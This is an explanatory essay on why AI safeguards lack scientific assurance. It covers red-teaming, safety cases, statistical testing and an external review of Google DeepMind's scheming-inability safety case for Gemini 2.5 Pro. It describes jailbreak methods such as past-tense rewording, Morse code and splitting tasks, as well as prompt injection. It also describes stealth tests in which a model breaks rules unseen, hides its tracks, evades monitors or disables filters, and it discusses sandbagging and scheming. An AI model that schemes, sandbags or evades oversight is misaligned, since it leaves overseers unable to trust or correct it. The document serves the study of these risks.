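# The limits of AI safeguards and the lack of scientific assurance that they work

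## What counts as scientific assurance that an AI system is safe

An AI safeguard is any measure people take to make a system less likely to fail, or to limit the harm if it does. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their developers say these models are safe enough to train, use and release. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated safety claim is true, with a justification that other people can check.

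Developers can apply safeguards at different stages of building and using a model. They can remove dangerous material from the training data. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. They can add filters that screen what users type and what the model produces; a separate model that does this screening is called a classifier. They can monitor the system in use for signs of misuse, or for harmful plans in the model's written reasoning. Access limits restrict who may use the system and for what. Isolation, or sandboxing, keeps a model that acts on its own away from the internet or from files it could damage.

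The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seventeen such techniques, each with a drawback. The report surveys the research and drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries. Content filters, for instance, are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers respond by combining several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. This helps to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons. If the same disguise gets a request past both the model's training and the filter, the two together stop little more than one would.

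### Not found, unlikely, ruled out

The claims "testers found no problem", "the problem is unlikely" and "the problem cannot happen" are often confused in press releases. Only the last two are about the system. The first describes the result of a search, so it can be true even if the system is dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues point out that when red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a safeguard fail, finds no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low. Flaws often escape a red team, especially one with little access or few resources. For example, researchers have got harmful answers out of safety-trained models merely by putting the request into the past tense. A tester who tried only present-tense requests could have honestly reported finding no failures. To conclude from such a result that failures are unlikely, one has to know how good the search was (how many attempts,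 by whom, against which version) and then estimate the failure rate.

A claim that something cannot happen needs even stronger evidence, normally a mathematical proof. Proofs about AI models exist, but they assume that test conditions match the conditions of use, and nobody can yet scale them to large models.

Keeping the three statements apart also helps in interpreting headlines. In July 2026 a scientific panel set up by the UN released its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) announced with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reported the conclusion that no one can currently guarantee that the technology won't cause catastrophic harm. Taken literally, this means only that nobody can say such harm "cannot happen", which is also true of an airliner. Bengio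 and colleagues identify a more serious problem. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical threshold for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They therefore lack that kind of support for saying the behaviour is "unlikely", which is the claim ordinary engineering relies on.

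### The chain from harm to claim

A developer might claim that a filter stops its chatbot from giving advice on biological weapons. To be credible, a safety claim like this needs a defined harm with an acceptable level of risk, a named system and use, evidence, an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and a check that the claim still holds after release.

A developer first has to define the harm it wants to prevent. "Weapons advice" could cover a virology textbook or the one laboratory step that a novice is missing. A question about the weak points of national plans against biological attack might come from a teacher or from an attacker, who should get different answers. The developer might draw the line at detailed help that would bring an untrained person materially closer to a weapon. It then has to say how much of this help may get through, and whether it is judging absolute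 risk, the total risk that a system poses, or marginal risk, the amount the system adds to the risk that exists without it. Some companies use marginal risk, which makes the risk from each release look modest, although small additions can accumulate over successive releases. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

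The claim also has to name the system. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model on their own machine without the filter. "The chatbot on our website withholds this advice" could then be true while "the model is safe" is false. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that safety is a property of the whole arrangement in which a model runs, including its tools, its memory and the people who review its output. Adding a search function, for example, may make answers more accurate but also let in web pages that carry an attacker's instructions. The paper offers a perspective and no new measurements, but the point is fairly clear without them.

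The evidence for the filter will mostly be counts of its errors. Testers send it harmful and harmless requests and record how many harmful ones it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. They should also try attackers' methods, such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data. An attacker may also split the task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations, so the filter can judge every message correctly and still fail at its purpose.

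The argument is the part that people most often leave unstated. Suppose the filter blocks 995 of 1,000 harmful test requests. It is tempting to conclude that an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance. But if the five that got through all used the same disguise, an attacker who learns that disguise may succeed nearly every time. The 99.5 percent is a fact about a list of requests. Turning it into a fact about attackers takes further premises, for instance that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers were, and each premise needs support of its own. (A safety case is a document that sets such an argument out in full.)

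A test result can stop being true once the system is in use. Someone may publish a new way to disguise requests, or the developer may put a newer model behind the same filter. Kasneci and Kasneci add that risk can build up gradually over a long conversation, or through material that the system stores and later retrieves as if it were established knowledge, so tests of single messages miss it. The developer therefore needs a way to notice when the original result no longer holds, and must decide in advance how to respond.

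### Six tests of credibility

Each part of the chain can fail in its own way, and the failures suggest what to ask of any safety claim.

1. Some observation would show the claim false. "Our filter is robust" excludes nothing. "Fewer than one in 1,000 requests of this kind, in these ten languages, gets detailed help" could turn out wrong by Friday.
2. Someone has measured the error rate, in both directions. A filter that blocks everything never misses.
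3. The test resembles real use, with the same tools, the same length of conversation and opponents who are trying as hard as real ones would.
4. Others can reproduce the result. Red-teaming is weak here: who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they play and which tools the model has can all change the outcome significantly.
5. Someone independent has checked it, with enough access for the check to mean something.
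6. The claim comes with an expiry condition, whether a date, a change of model or a new kind of attack.

The criteria can conflict. Publishing every test request lets others repeat the experiment, but it also shows attackers what the developer has already thought of. Sharing the requests with only a few trusted outsiders is a compromise that does more for independence than for reproducibility.

Real figures tend to pass some of the six tests. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a chart of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working. The chart shows how often attackers succeeded within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, measured shortly after each release. The rate fell over the period but was still relatively high at the end. These are proper measurements, with numbers and dates, and the results could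 have been different. But real attackers do not stop at ten attempts, and the figures come from the developers.

### Why methods from engineering transfer badly

Engineers have long made dangerous machines acceptably safe, so the obvious plan is to borrow their methods. Janků, Reddel and colleagues tried this in *We have no science of safe AI*, a report from the think tank International Center for Future Generations. Their scheme, similar to the safety standard for car electronics, grades a hazard on severity, exposure (which they define as the likelihood that the system fails) and controllability (how much control the user keeps). For advanced AI, they could argue that severity might be very high, but they found no robust way to estimate exposure and no standard measure of controllability.

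A model's safety is hard to establish largely because its behaviour is learned. An engineer can test a brake against the specification it was designed to meet, but nobody specifies in advance what a frontier model will do. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on an objective, such as predicting the next word or pleasing human raters, that captures only part of what the developer wants. When the model misbehaves, researchers often cannot trace how the input led to the output, and there is no faulty part to replace.

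The uses of an AI model are open-ended too. Safety standards are normally written for a particular use, so drugs and aircraft have different ones, but the same model can help to design an aircraft and assess a drug. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the think tank's report, described the tester's position in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU: "we don't know how to test for bugs we haven't seen before". Janků and colleagues would therefore base the standard on what a model can do, regardless of how its owner uses it or whether the owner releases it. This is in tension with the rule that a safety claim should name a use. How much a claim about one use covers depends largely on whether the developer controls how the model is used. For example, a promise about the official website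 covers very little if thieves can copy the model.

Finally, AI models change every few months. Confidence in a machine comes partly from years of service, and a frontier model is usually succeeded by a new one before it can build up that record. Janků and colleagues contrast this with older technologies that stay largely the same once in use. They overstate the contrast slightly, since cars also get software updates, but AI models do change faster.

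The engineering tradition still has some use for AI. Researchers have already adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of separate failures, and methods that trace how accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as intended. These procedures carry over fairly well, but most of the numbers that should go into them are missing.

### Evidence gaps, and the claim that no science exists

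The central problem, according to Bengio and colleagues' review of evidence published before December 2025, is that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They call this the evaluation gap. They cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

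There is also little evidence on how well safeguards work across the variety of real uses, how to measure the severity and prevalence of the newer risks, or whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Outsiders are poorly placed to fill these gaps. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so independent teams cannot repeat the work. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public.

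Janků and colleagues go further and say that no science of safe AI exists yet. Their report is undated, but its newest sources are from August 2024, so it describes an earlier generation of models. They give three reasons for their claim.

One claim is that nobody has the standards or metrics to say how safe is safe enough. It has held up best, though it needs updating. In 2025, twelve companies published or revised documents describing how they will manage severe risks, so some framework now exists. But the documents typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind aviation and nuclear power use.

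The review also argues that the common safety techniques all fall short. Training on human ratings suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, and a person with access to the weights can undo the suppression for as little as 200 dollars. Capability tests cannot cover every way a model might express a dangerous skill, and small changes in the wording of a prompt shift the results. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is difficult because a single unit may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. These criticisms are fair and show that none of the three techniques can guarantee safety, but they leave open whether a combination of safeguards measurably reduces risk. The review also does not cover filters.

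The argument is weakest on its last ground, low investment. The report's most striking figure is its claim that drug companies spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety. The report divides 90 percent, the share of pharmaceutical research budgets that goes to testing and quality assurance, by 2 percent, the share of published AI research that is about safety. One is a share of money and the other a share of papers, so the ratio is meaningless. Even a sound figure would be evidence of neglect, not of a lack of knowledge. The related charge of "safety-washing", passing off gains in capability as gains in safety, has better support. A study cited in the report found that about half of the usual safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation is 81.2 percent. A rising score on such a test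 doesn't show whether a model is safer or simply knows more.

Janků and colleagues soften the claim to "(almost) no science" on their last page, and only the softer version is defensible. Researchers can measure how often a given attack beats a given filter and how that rate changes from one model to the next. But they have no accepted way to use these measurements to estimate the risk that a released system poses to people.

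## How a safety case is built and where it can fail

Developers can try to use measurements to assess risk in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal adoption by Britain's nuclear industry to 1965. People who build cars, run hospitals or manage high-rise buildings have adopted it since. AI researchers began to take a serious interest in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies on severe risks.

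### From top claim to residual doubt

Many AI safety cases use the notation Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. A case is drawn as a tree, with one claim at the top, smaller claims below it, evidence at the bottom and an argument at every join.

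Suppose the developer of the weapons filter in the previous section wants to build a safety case. The top claim might be that fewer than one in 10,000 serious attempts to get detailed weapons help from the developer's website succeed. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims: the filter stops almost all harmful requests, users cannot reach the model except through the filter, and staff find and fix new disguises within a day.

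The author has to justify the split by explaining why the sub-claims, if true, make the top claim true. Users of CAE call this justification a side-warrant. Here the sub-claims might not be enough, because an attacker who breaks the task into innocent-looking pieces could succeed even if every sub-claim were true.

Each sub-claim then needs evidence, again with an argument connecting the two. For the filter's test results, the argument would be a reason to think that real attackers resemble the testers. AI safety cases sometimes omit this argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

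The author also has to look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would invalidate a step of the case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false. For example, a jailbreak (an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block) disproves the claim about the filter if it works every time. Others show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the testers took their requests from the list the developer used to train the filter, the filter may still be good, but the test hasn't shown that it is.

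An author can answer a defeater by fixing the system, adding evidence or narrowing the claim. Whatever these don't resolve is residual doubt. The case is unfinished until someone has judged how much risk that doubt poses, disclosed the risk to the people who rely on the case, and accepted it.

Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, requires people to keep working on a safety case until they reach "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. This is less than certainty, since small doubts may remain if they would make no difference. But it obliges people to look for flaws, for instance by writing counter-cases, which are worked-out arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. With AI, it is hard to judge whether any credible doubts remain. Nobody specifies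 in advance what a frontier model will do, so a reviewer who has no doubts left may have failed to imagine some.

### Unable, contained or trustworthy

The simplest safety argument for an AI model is that it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm. This is called an inability argument, and the cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues criticise is an example. To make this argument, the developer does not need to know what the model would try to do or how good its safeguards are. But developers work to improve their models, and each improvement weakens the argument.

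Once a model might be capable enough to cause serious harm, the developer can argue that its safeguards would prevent that harm. It then has to show that filters, monitoring and access limits would work even if the user, or the model itself, tried to get round them. Google DeepMind moved towards this kind of argument in August 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios to reach an early alert threshold. The company had not settled whether the model had crossed the danger level, but it added safeguards and stated that, according to an internal safety case, they addressed the risks it had identified. Because that case is internal, outsiders cannot check its quality.

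The most ambitious argument is that the model is trustworthy and would not cause the harm even if it could and nothing stopped it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched such a case in 2025. It relies on debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Good behaviour is not enough to show that a model is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy model may also behave well while people are watching.

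All of these arguments can be absolute or comparative. Lee and colleagues observe that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. This claim about marginal risk supports the system's safety only to the extent that the baseline is safe, and in many cases nobody ever formally certified the baseline.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did so without a key safety report, which critics saw as a breach of the company's public commitments. In May, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published a safety case about one particular danger, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined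 it almost a year later. On their account the argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out the relevant facts about one's own setting and use them. If harm requires both abilities, the absence of either one rules it out. This reasoning is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises that harm requires both abilities and that at least one is absent.

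Google DeepMind supported the first premise differently for each ability. For situational awareness, it cited what it called expert consensus, based on two papers about how misaligned models might deceive their overseers. For stealth, it argued that companies' oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company or taking it over. It concluded that an AI model under comparable oversight would also need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

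The second premise rests on tests in which Google DeepMind set the model five stealth challenges and compared its scores with those of people. Each challenge required the model to achieve a devious aim without raising suspicion. In one, the model handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, provided an overseer does not catch it. Other challenges measure whether the model can cover its tracks or phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it.

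The eleven situational-awareness challenges test whether the model can work out how its own environment constrains it and then change those constraints. For example, it may have to find and switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges. On the stealth challenges, it succeeded about 44 percent of the time at sabotaging a decision and about 35 percent of the time on Oversight Pattern, both similar to human performance, but it did poorly on the other three. On eight of the awareness challenges, it never succeeded in 50 attempts. Its best awareness result was 42 percent, on a task that required it to give itself access to a disabled tool. Google DeepMind judged that the model fell short on both abilities.

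The argument needs the model to fall short on only one of the two abilities, stealth or awareness. Falling short on both adds protection, but less if a single cause could make both findings wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the company had a 10 percent chance of being wrong about stealth and a 10 percent chance of being wrong about awareness. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be 1 percent. But a model that deliberately underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would fail both sets of tests while having both abilities. If that were the main way to be wrong, the chance of both errors would be close to 10 percent, and the second set of tests would have added almost nothing.

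### What six outsiders made of it

The review took six people about one day a week for three months. The closest earlier work is by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, had co-invented. Their complaints that the case breaks the conventions of CAE matter less than their complaints about substance.

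They praised much of the safety case. They thought its top claim was clear and did not require the harder proof that the model's aims are good. They called the tests thoughtful and commended the company for making them open source. They also found the case more explicit than most public safety justifications for frontier models about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters.

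Many of the reviewers' objections are about missing information. Google DeepMind never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which was more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Google DeepMind also didn't provide a model of the system, so a reader cannot tell whether the case covers only the language model or also the tools, memory and monitoring around it. The case applies to "internal deployment", which might mean a research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search.

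These gaps make it impossible to say how much evidence would be enough, though they don't show that the conclusion is false. A few weak tests might be enough for a model that helps researchers inside a sealed environment, but they would be far too few for one that edits the software on billions of phones.

The objection to the employee analogy is more damaging. In one box of its diagram, Google DeepMind claims that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and lists "threat modelling and examples" as support. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, and they also found counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the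 market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

Only the CrowdStrike incident strictly counts, because the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. Both were accidents, but Google DeepMind can only partly dismiss them on the grounds that its safety case concerns deliberate schemers. The headline claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which doesn't mention scheming. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would catch serious harm whatever its cause, but the CrowdStrike incident refutes that assumption.

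The counter-examples also cast doubt on the narrower claim about scheming. If one careless change can do billions of dollars of damage, a saboteur may need only to make a change that looks careless. It would still have to know which change to make, which is harder than making one by accident, but this takes technical skill more than stealth. An appendix to the review mentions a closer parallel, the Société Générale affair, in which a trader who was no expert in deception hid enormous bets from his supervisors at the French bank.

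The natural fix is to lower the required level of stealth. The tests then have to show that the model lacks this lesser ability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had already performed about as well as people on two of the five challenges.

Another serious problem with the argument is that the tests examined only the language model. The reviewers described a realistic deployment as having eleven components, including the language model, memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human approval. The other components can supply what the model lacks. A prompt may contain internal details that the model would otherwise have to find out, and software that strings many small actions together may produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious.

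Google DeepMind's argument has a weak premise whichever way stealth and awareness are defined. If they are abilities of the model alone, harm may not require them, so the first premise is in doubt. If they are abilities of the whole system, the tests did not measure them, so the second premise has little support.

The reviewers' assessment of the evidence weakens the safety case but does not refute it. They asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. The results are strong evidence if this ratio is large and almost no evidence if it is close to one. The reviewers graded the evidence in words because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective to publish. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter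 in use. Nine of the eleven awareness challenges are variations on one task, noticing that a configuration file needs changing, so the reviewers think the suite contains about three distinct tests.

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases. The one on evaluations collects these problems and adds sandbagging, which Google DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out. It also objects that the tests only record what the model did, when the claim is about what it is unable to do. This is probably the most troublesome objection to inability arguments of any kind, since better tests narrow that gap but do not close it. The reviewers' complaint that the case lacks a "proof" against sandbagging is less fair, because nobody knows how to give one.

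According to the counter-case about human oversight, employees are a poor analogy for AI systems. AI systems work faster and produce more than people can review, and many copies of the same model can make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. In Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection. The company had already raised several of these worries, including speed and the commercial pressure to oversee AI less closely than staff. It still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The objection is central to the argument because the level of stealth that the case demands depends on strong oversight.

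The remaining counter-case concerns everything apart from the product: how the company controls updates, who checks the testing software, who can veto a release, and whether staff can report problems without blame. It is an argument against relying on test scores alone to justify deploying a system that might cause severe harm. Answering it requires more evidence but no change to the claim about the model.

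The review therefore supports the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the spring of 2025, was bad at most of the scheming tasks its developer gave it, but not the broad claim that the model could not cause severe harm.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the safety case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, gives some support to the view that the case was meant as research. It describes the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them.

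Google DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors of the model within about four months, so by the company's own terms it had lapsed well before the review appeared in April 2026. The company did repeat the tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and reported that the model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It left out a fifth stealth challenge, assuming the model would solve it as earlier models had. For the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported gains on misalignment tests but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the level, and gave no details. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates to April 2026, lists a capability level specifically for stealth and situational awareness.

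### Borrowed from engineering, but how much of it?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think the problems go beyond one company. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of its method. These researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The York group argues that this record is no longer a reason to use safety cases if the techniques used in those industries are not adopted too.

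The York group's main criticism is that AI researchers mostly write about safety cases as arguments made at the moment of release. The researchers test the finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and argue on that basis that release is safe. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The group points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is a small part of the argument. A proper case for an AI model would therefore include development choices, such as whether to remove weapons-related material from the training data.

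This criticism is reasonable, and it is consistent with the reviewers' counter-case about relying on the product alone. But it is hard to act on, because AI developers can seldom say how much a training decision reduces the chance of scheming, whereas aircraft engineers can usually say how a design change affects the chance that a part will fail. A record of careful decisions is good evidence of diligence, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that someone knows what effect those decisions have.

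The York group's own example starts from the fact that developers cannot fully remove weapons knowledge from training data. Training on human ratings reduces the danger but is imperfect, so the group adds a method that trains the model to reason about its safety rules. The developer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Each step is sensible, but none comes with an estimate of that risk. The group expects many quantitative methods from engineering to work poorly for AI.

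### False confidence

An older objection to safety cases is that they make people overconfident. The author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for support. If the author is also the company that wants to sell the system, commercial interest adds to this confirmation bias. The result may be a long, orderly document that convinces its readers even though writing it uncovered no hazards.

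The classic example of a safety case failing is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod, XV230, had a safety case but was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an inquiry into the loss, which reported in 2009. Feakins and colleagues cite his report for the idea of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion everyone already holds.

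Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection to AI safety cases in 2025. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks the format makes people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism is of the AI version of safety cases.

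The Nimrod's safety case came out of the same tradition that the York group wants AI developers to learn from. It still became a paperwork exercise, despite decades of experience, established standards and a known operating environment, and AI developers have less of all three. A better version of the method would probably help, but the Nimrod is evidence that the method alone does not stop people's desire for a particular answer from biasing the case.

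A more promising remedy is to have someone argue the other side. The reviewers of the Gemini case found the counter-examples by trying to show that the system was unsafe. Some AI researchers have proposed making this routine by pairing every safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities have examined and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That may be so, but the counter-cases in the Gemini review served much the same purpose and worked well.

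Defenders of safety cases say that the format exposes assumptions that are hidden in other documents, and the Gemini case is quite good evidence for this. The reviewers could attack the claim about human oversight because Google DeepMind had put it in its own box, with a label for the evidence meant to support it. The table of results in the Deep Think model card, by contrast, lists only the scores and the verdict that the model has not reached the level, so a reader who doubts the verdict has to guess at the reasoning that connects them.

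The advantage disappears if the company keeps the case to itself, and sharing it does little good unless critical readers examine it. It is also unclear whether companies will produce strong cases quickly enough. There is little evidence so far that review works. Most of it comes from one review of one published case, in which the reviewers assessed their own usefulness and did not report that Google DeepMind changed any decision as a result. But the team noticed much of what they found on a first reading, before the structured analysis began, and the members with the most experience of AI and safety assurance spotted the most. A company could learn a lot about the weaknesses in its argument from a few such readers in a week.

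## How much safety a clean test record can show

A safety case often rests on a run of tests in which nothing went wrong. For example, a developer sends 10,000 harmful requests to its filter, the filter blocks every one, and the developer reports zero failures. A standard calculation gives the level of safety this result supports, which is usually lower than people expect.

Suppose the system has the same probability p of failing on every test, and suppose the tests are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at luck that would occur 5 percent of the time, so they look for the p that solves

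(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 10,000. Over a billion conversations, that rate would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer cannot tell from the clean record. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion conversations, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

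If a safeguard fails some of the tests, similar reasoning gives error bars, a range of failure rates that fit the result. The filter described earlier blocked 995 of 1,000 harmful requests, so its measured failure rate is 0.5 percent. The 95 percent error bars run from about 0.16 to 1.2 percent, so the true rate could be more than twice the measured one.

### Three billion clean hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not absurd. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. But by the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion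 failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single test system running continuously.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers should expect to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli, both NASA researchers, thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

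Butler and Finelli also examined whether one can predict a program's reliability by plotting how it improves as programmers fix bugs and extrapolating the trend. In one experiment, six rounds of fixes cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. When they extended the trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Debugging finds the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain hardly ever appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

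A short test can, however, cover years of operation if a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can supply them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet the aviation target after an expected 16 days. Language models receive inputs far more often, but a developer can still shorten testing by running thousands of copies in parallel, which is much easier than flying thousands of aircraft.

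Returning to the subject, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Other doubts then become more important, they argued, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle", the means of deciding if an output is correct, deserves trust. With a language model, the oracle is usually a person or another model reading the answers. If it notices only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. (A test may also measure the wrong thing altogether, which no number of repetitions can fix.)

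According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### What the tester believed beforehand

Engineers know how they built a system as well as how it performed in tests, and both should inform their estimate of how often it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini therefore use a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it after seeing the test results.

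Suppose an observer with almost no prior knowledge of a system watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To reach the same confidence about the next billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

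The paper then considers an observer with real prior beliefs. Suppose the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the team has tested it for only 1,000 hours without failure. In the paper's main example, an observer who concludes that the system meets this requirement must already have believed that its chance of surviving a million hours was 45.8 percent. The test raised this to 50 percent, so nearly all of the observer's final confidence was there before the test.

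A clean test raises an observer's confidence roughly in proportion to how surprising the result was. The observer in the example had given the system a 92 percent chance of getting through the 1,000 hours and a 45.8 percent chance of lasting a million, and 45.8 divided by 0.92 is about 50. A more doubtful observer would learn more from the test. Someone who gave the system a 50 percent chance of passing and a 25 percent chance of lasting a million hours would also end at 50 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's example therefore slightly understates what testing can show, but a test that everyone expected the system to pass still cannot change confidence much.

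An obvious source for the prior is the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this is generous, because it assumes the new project is similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The problem is worse for AI, because developers build a new frontier model to do things the old one could not.

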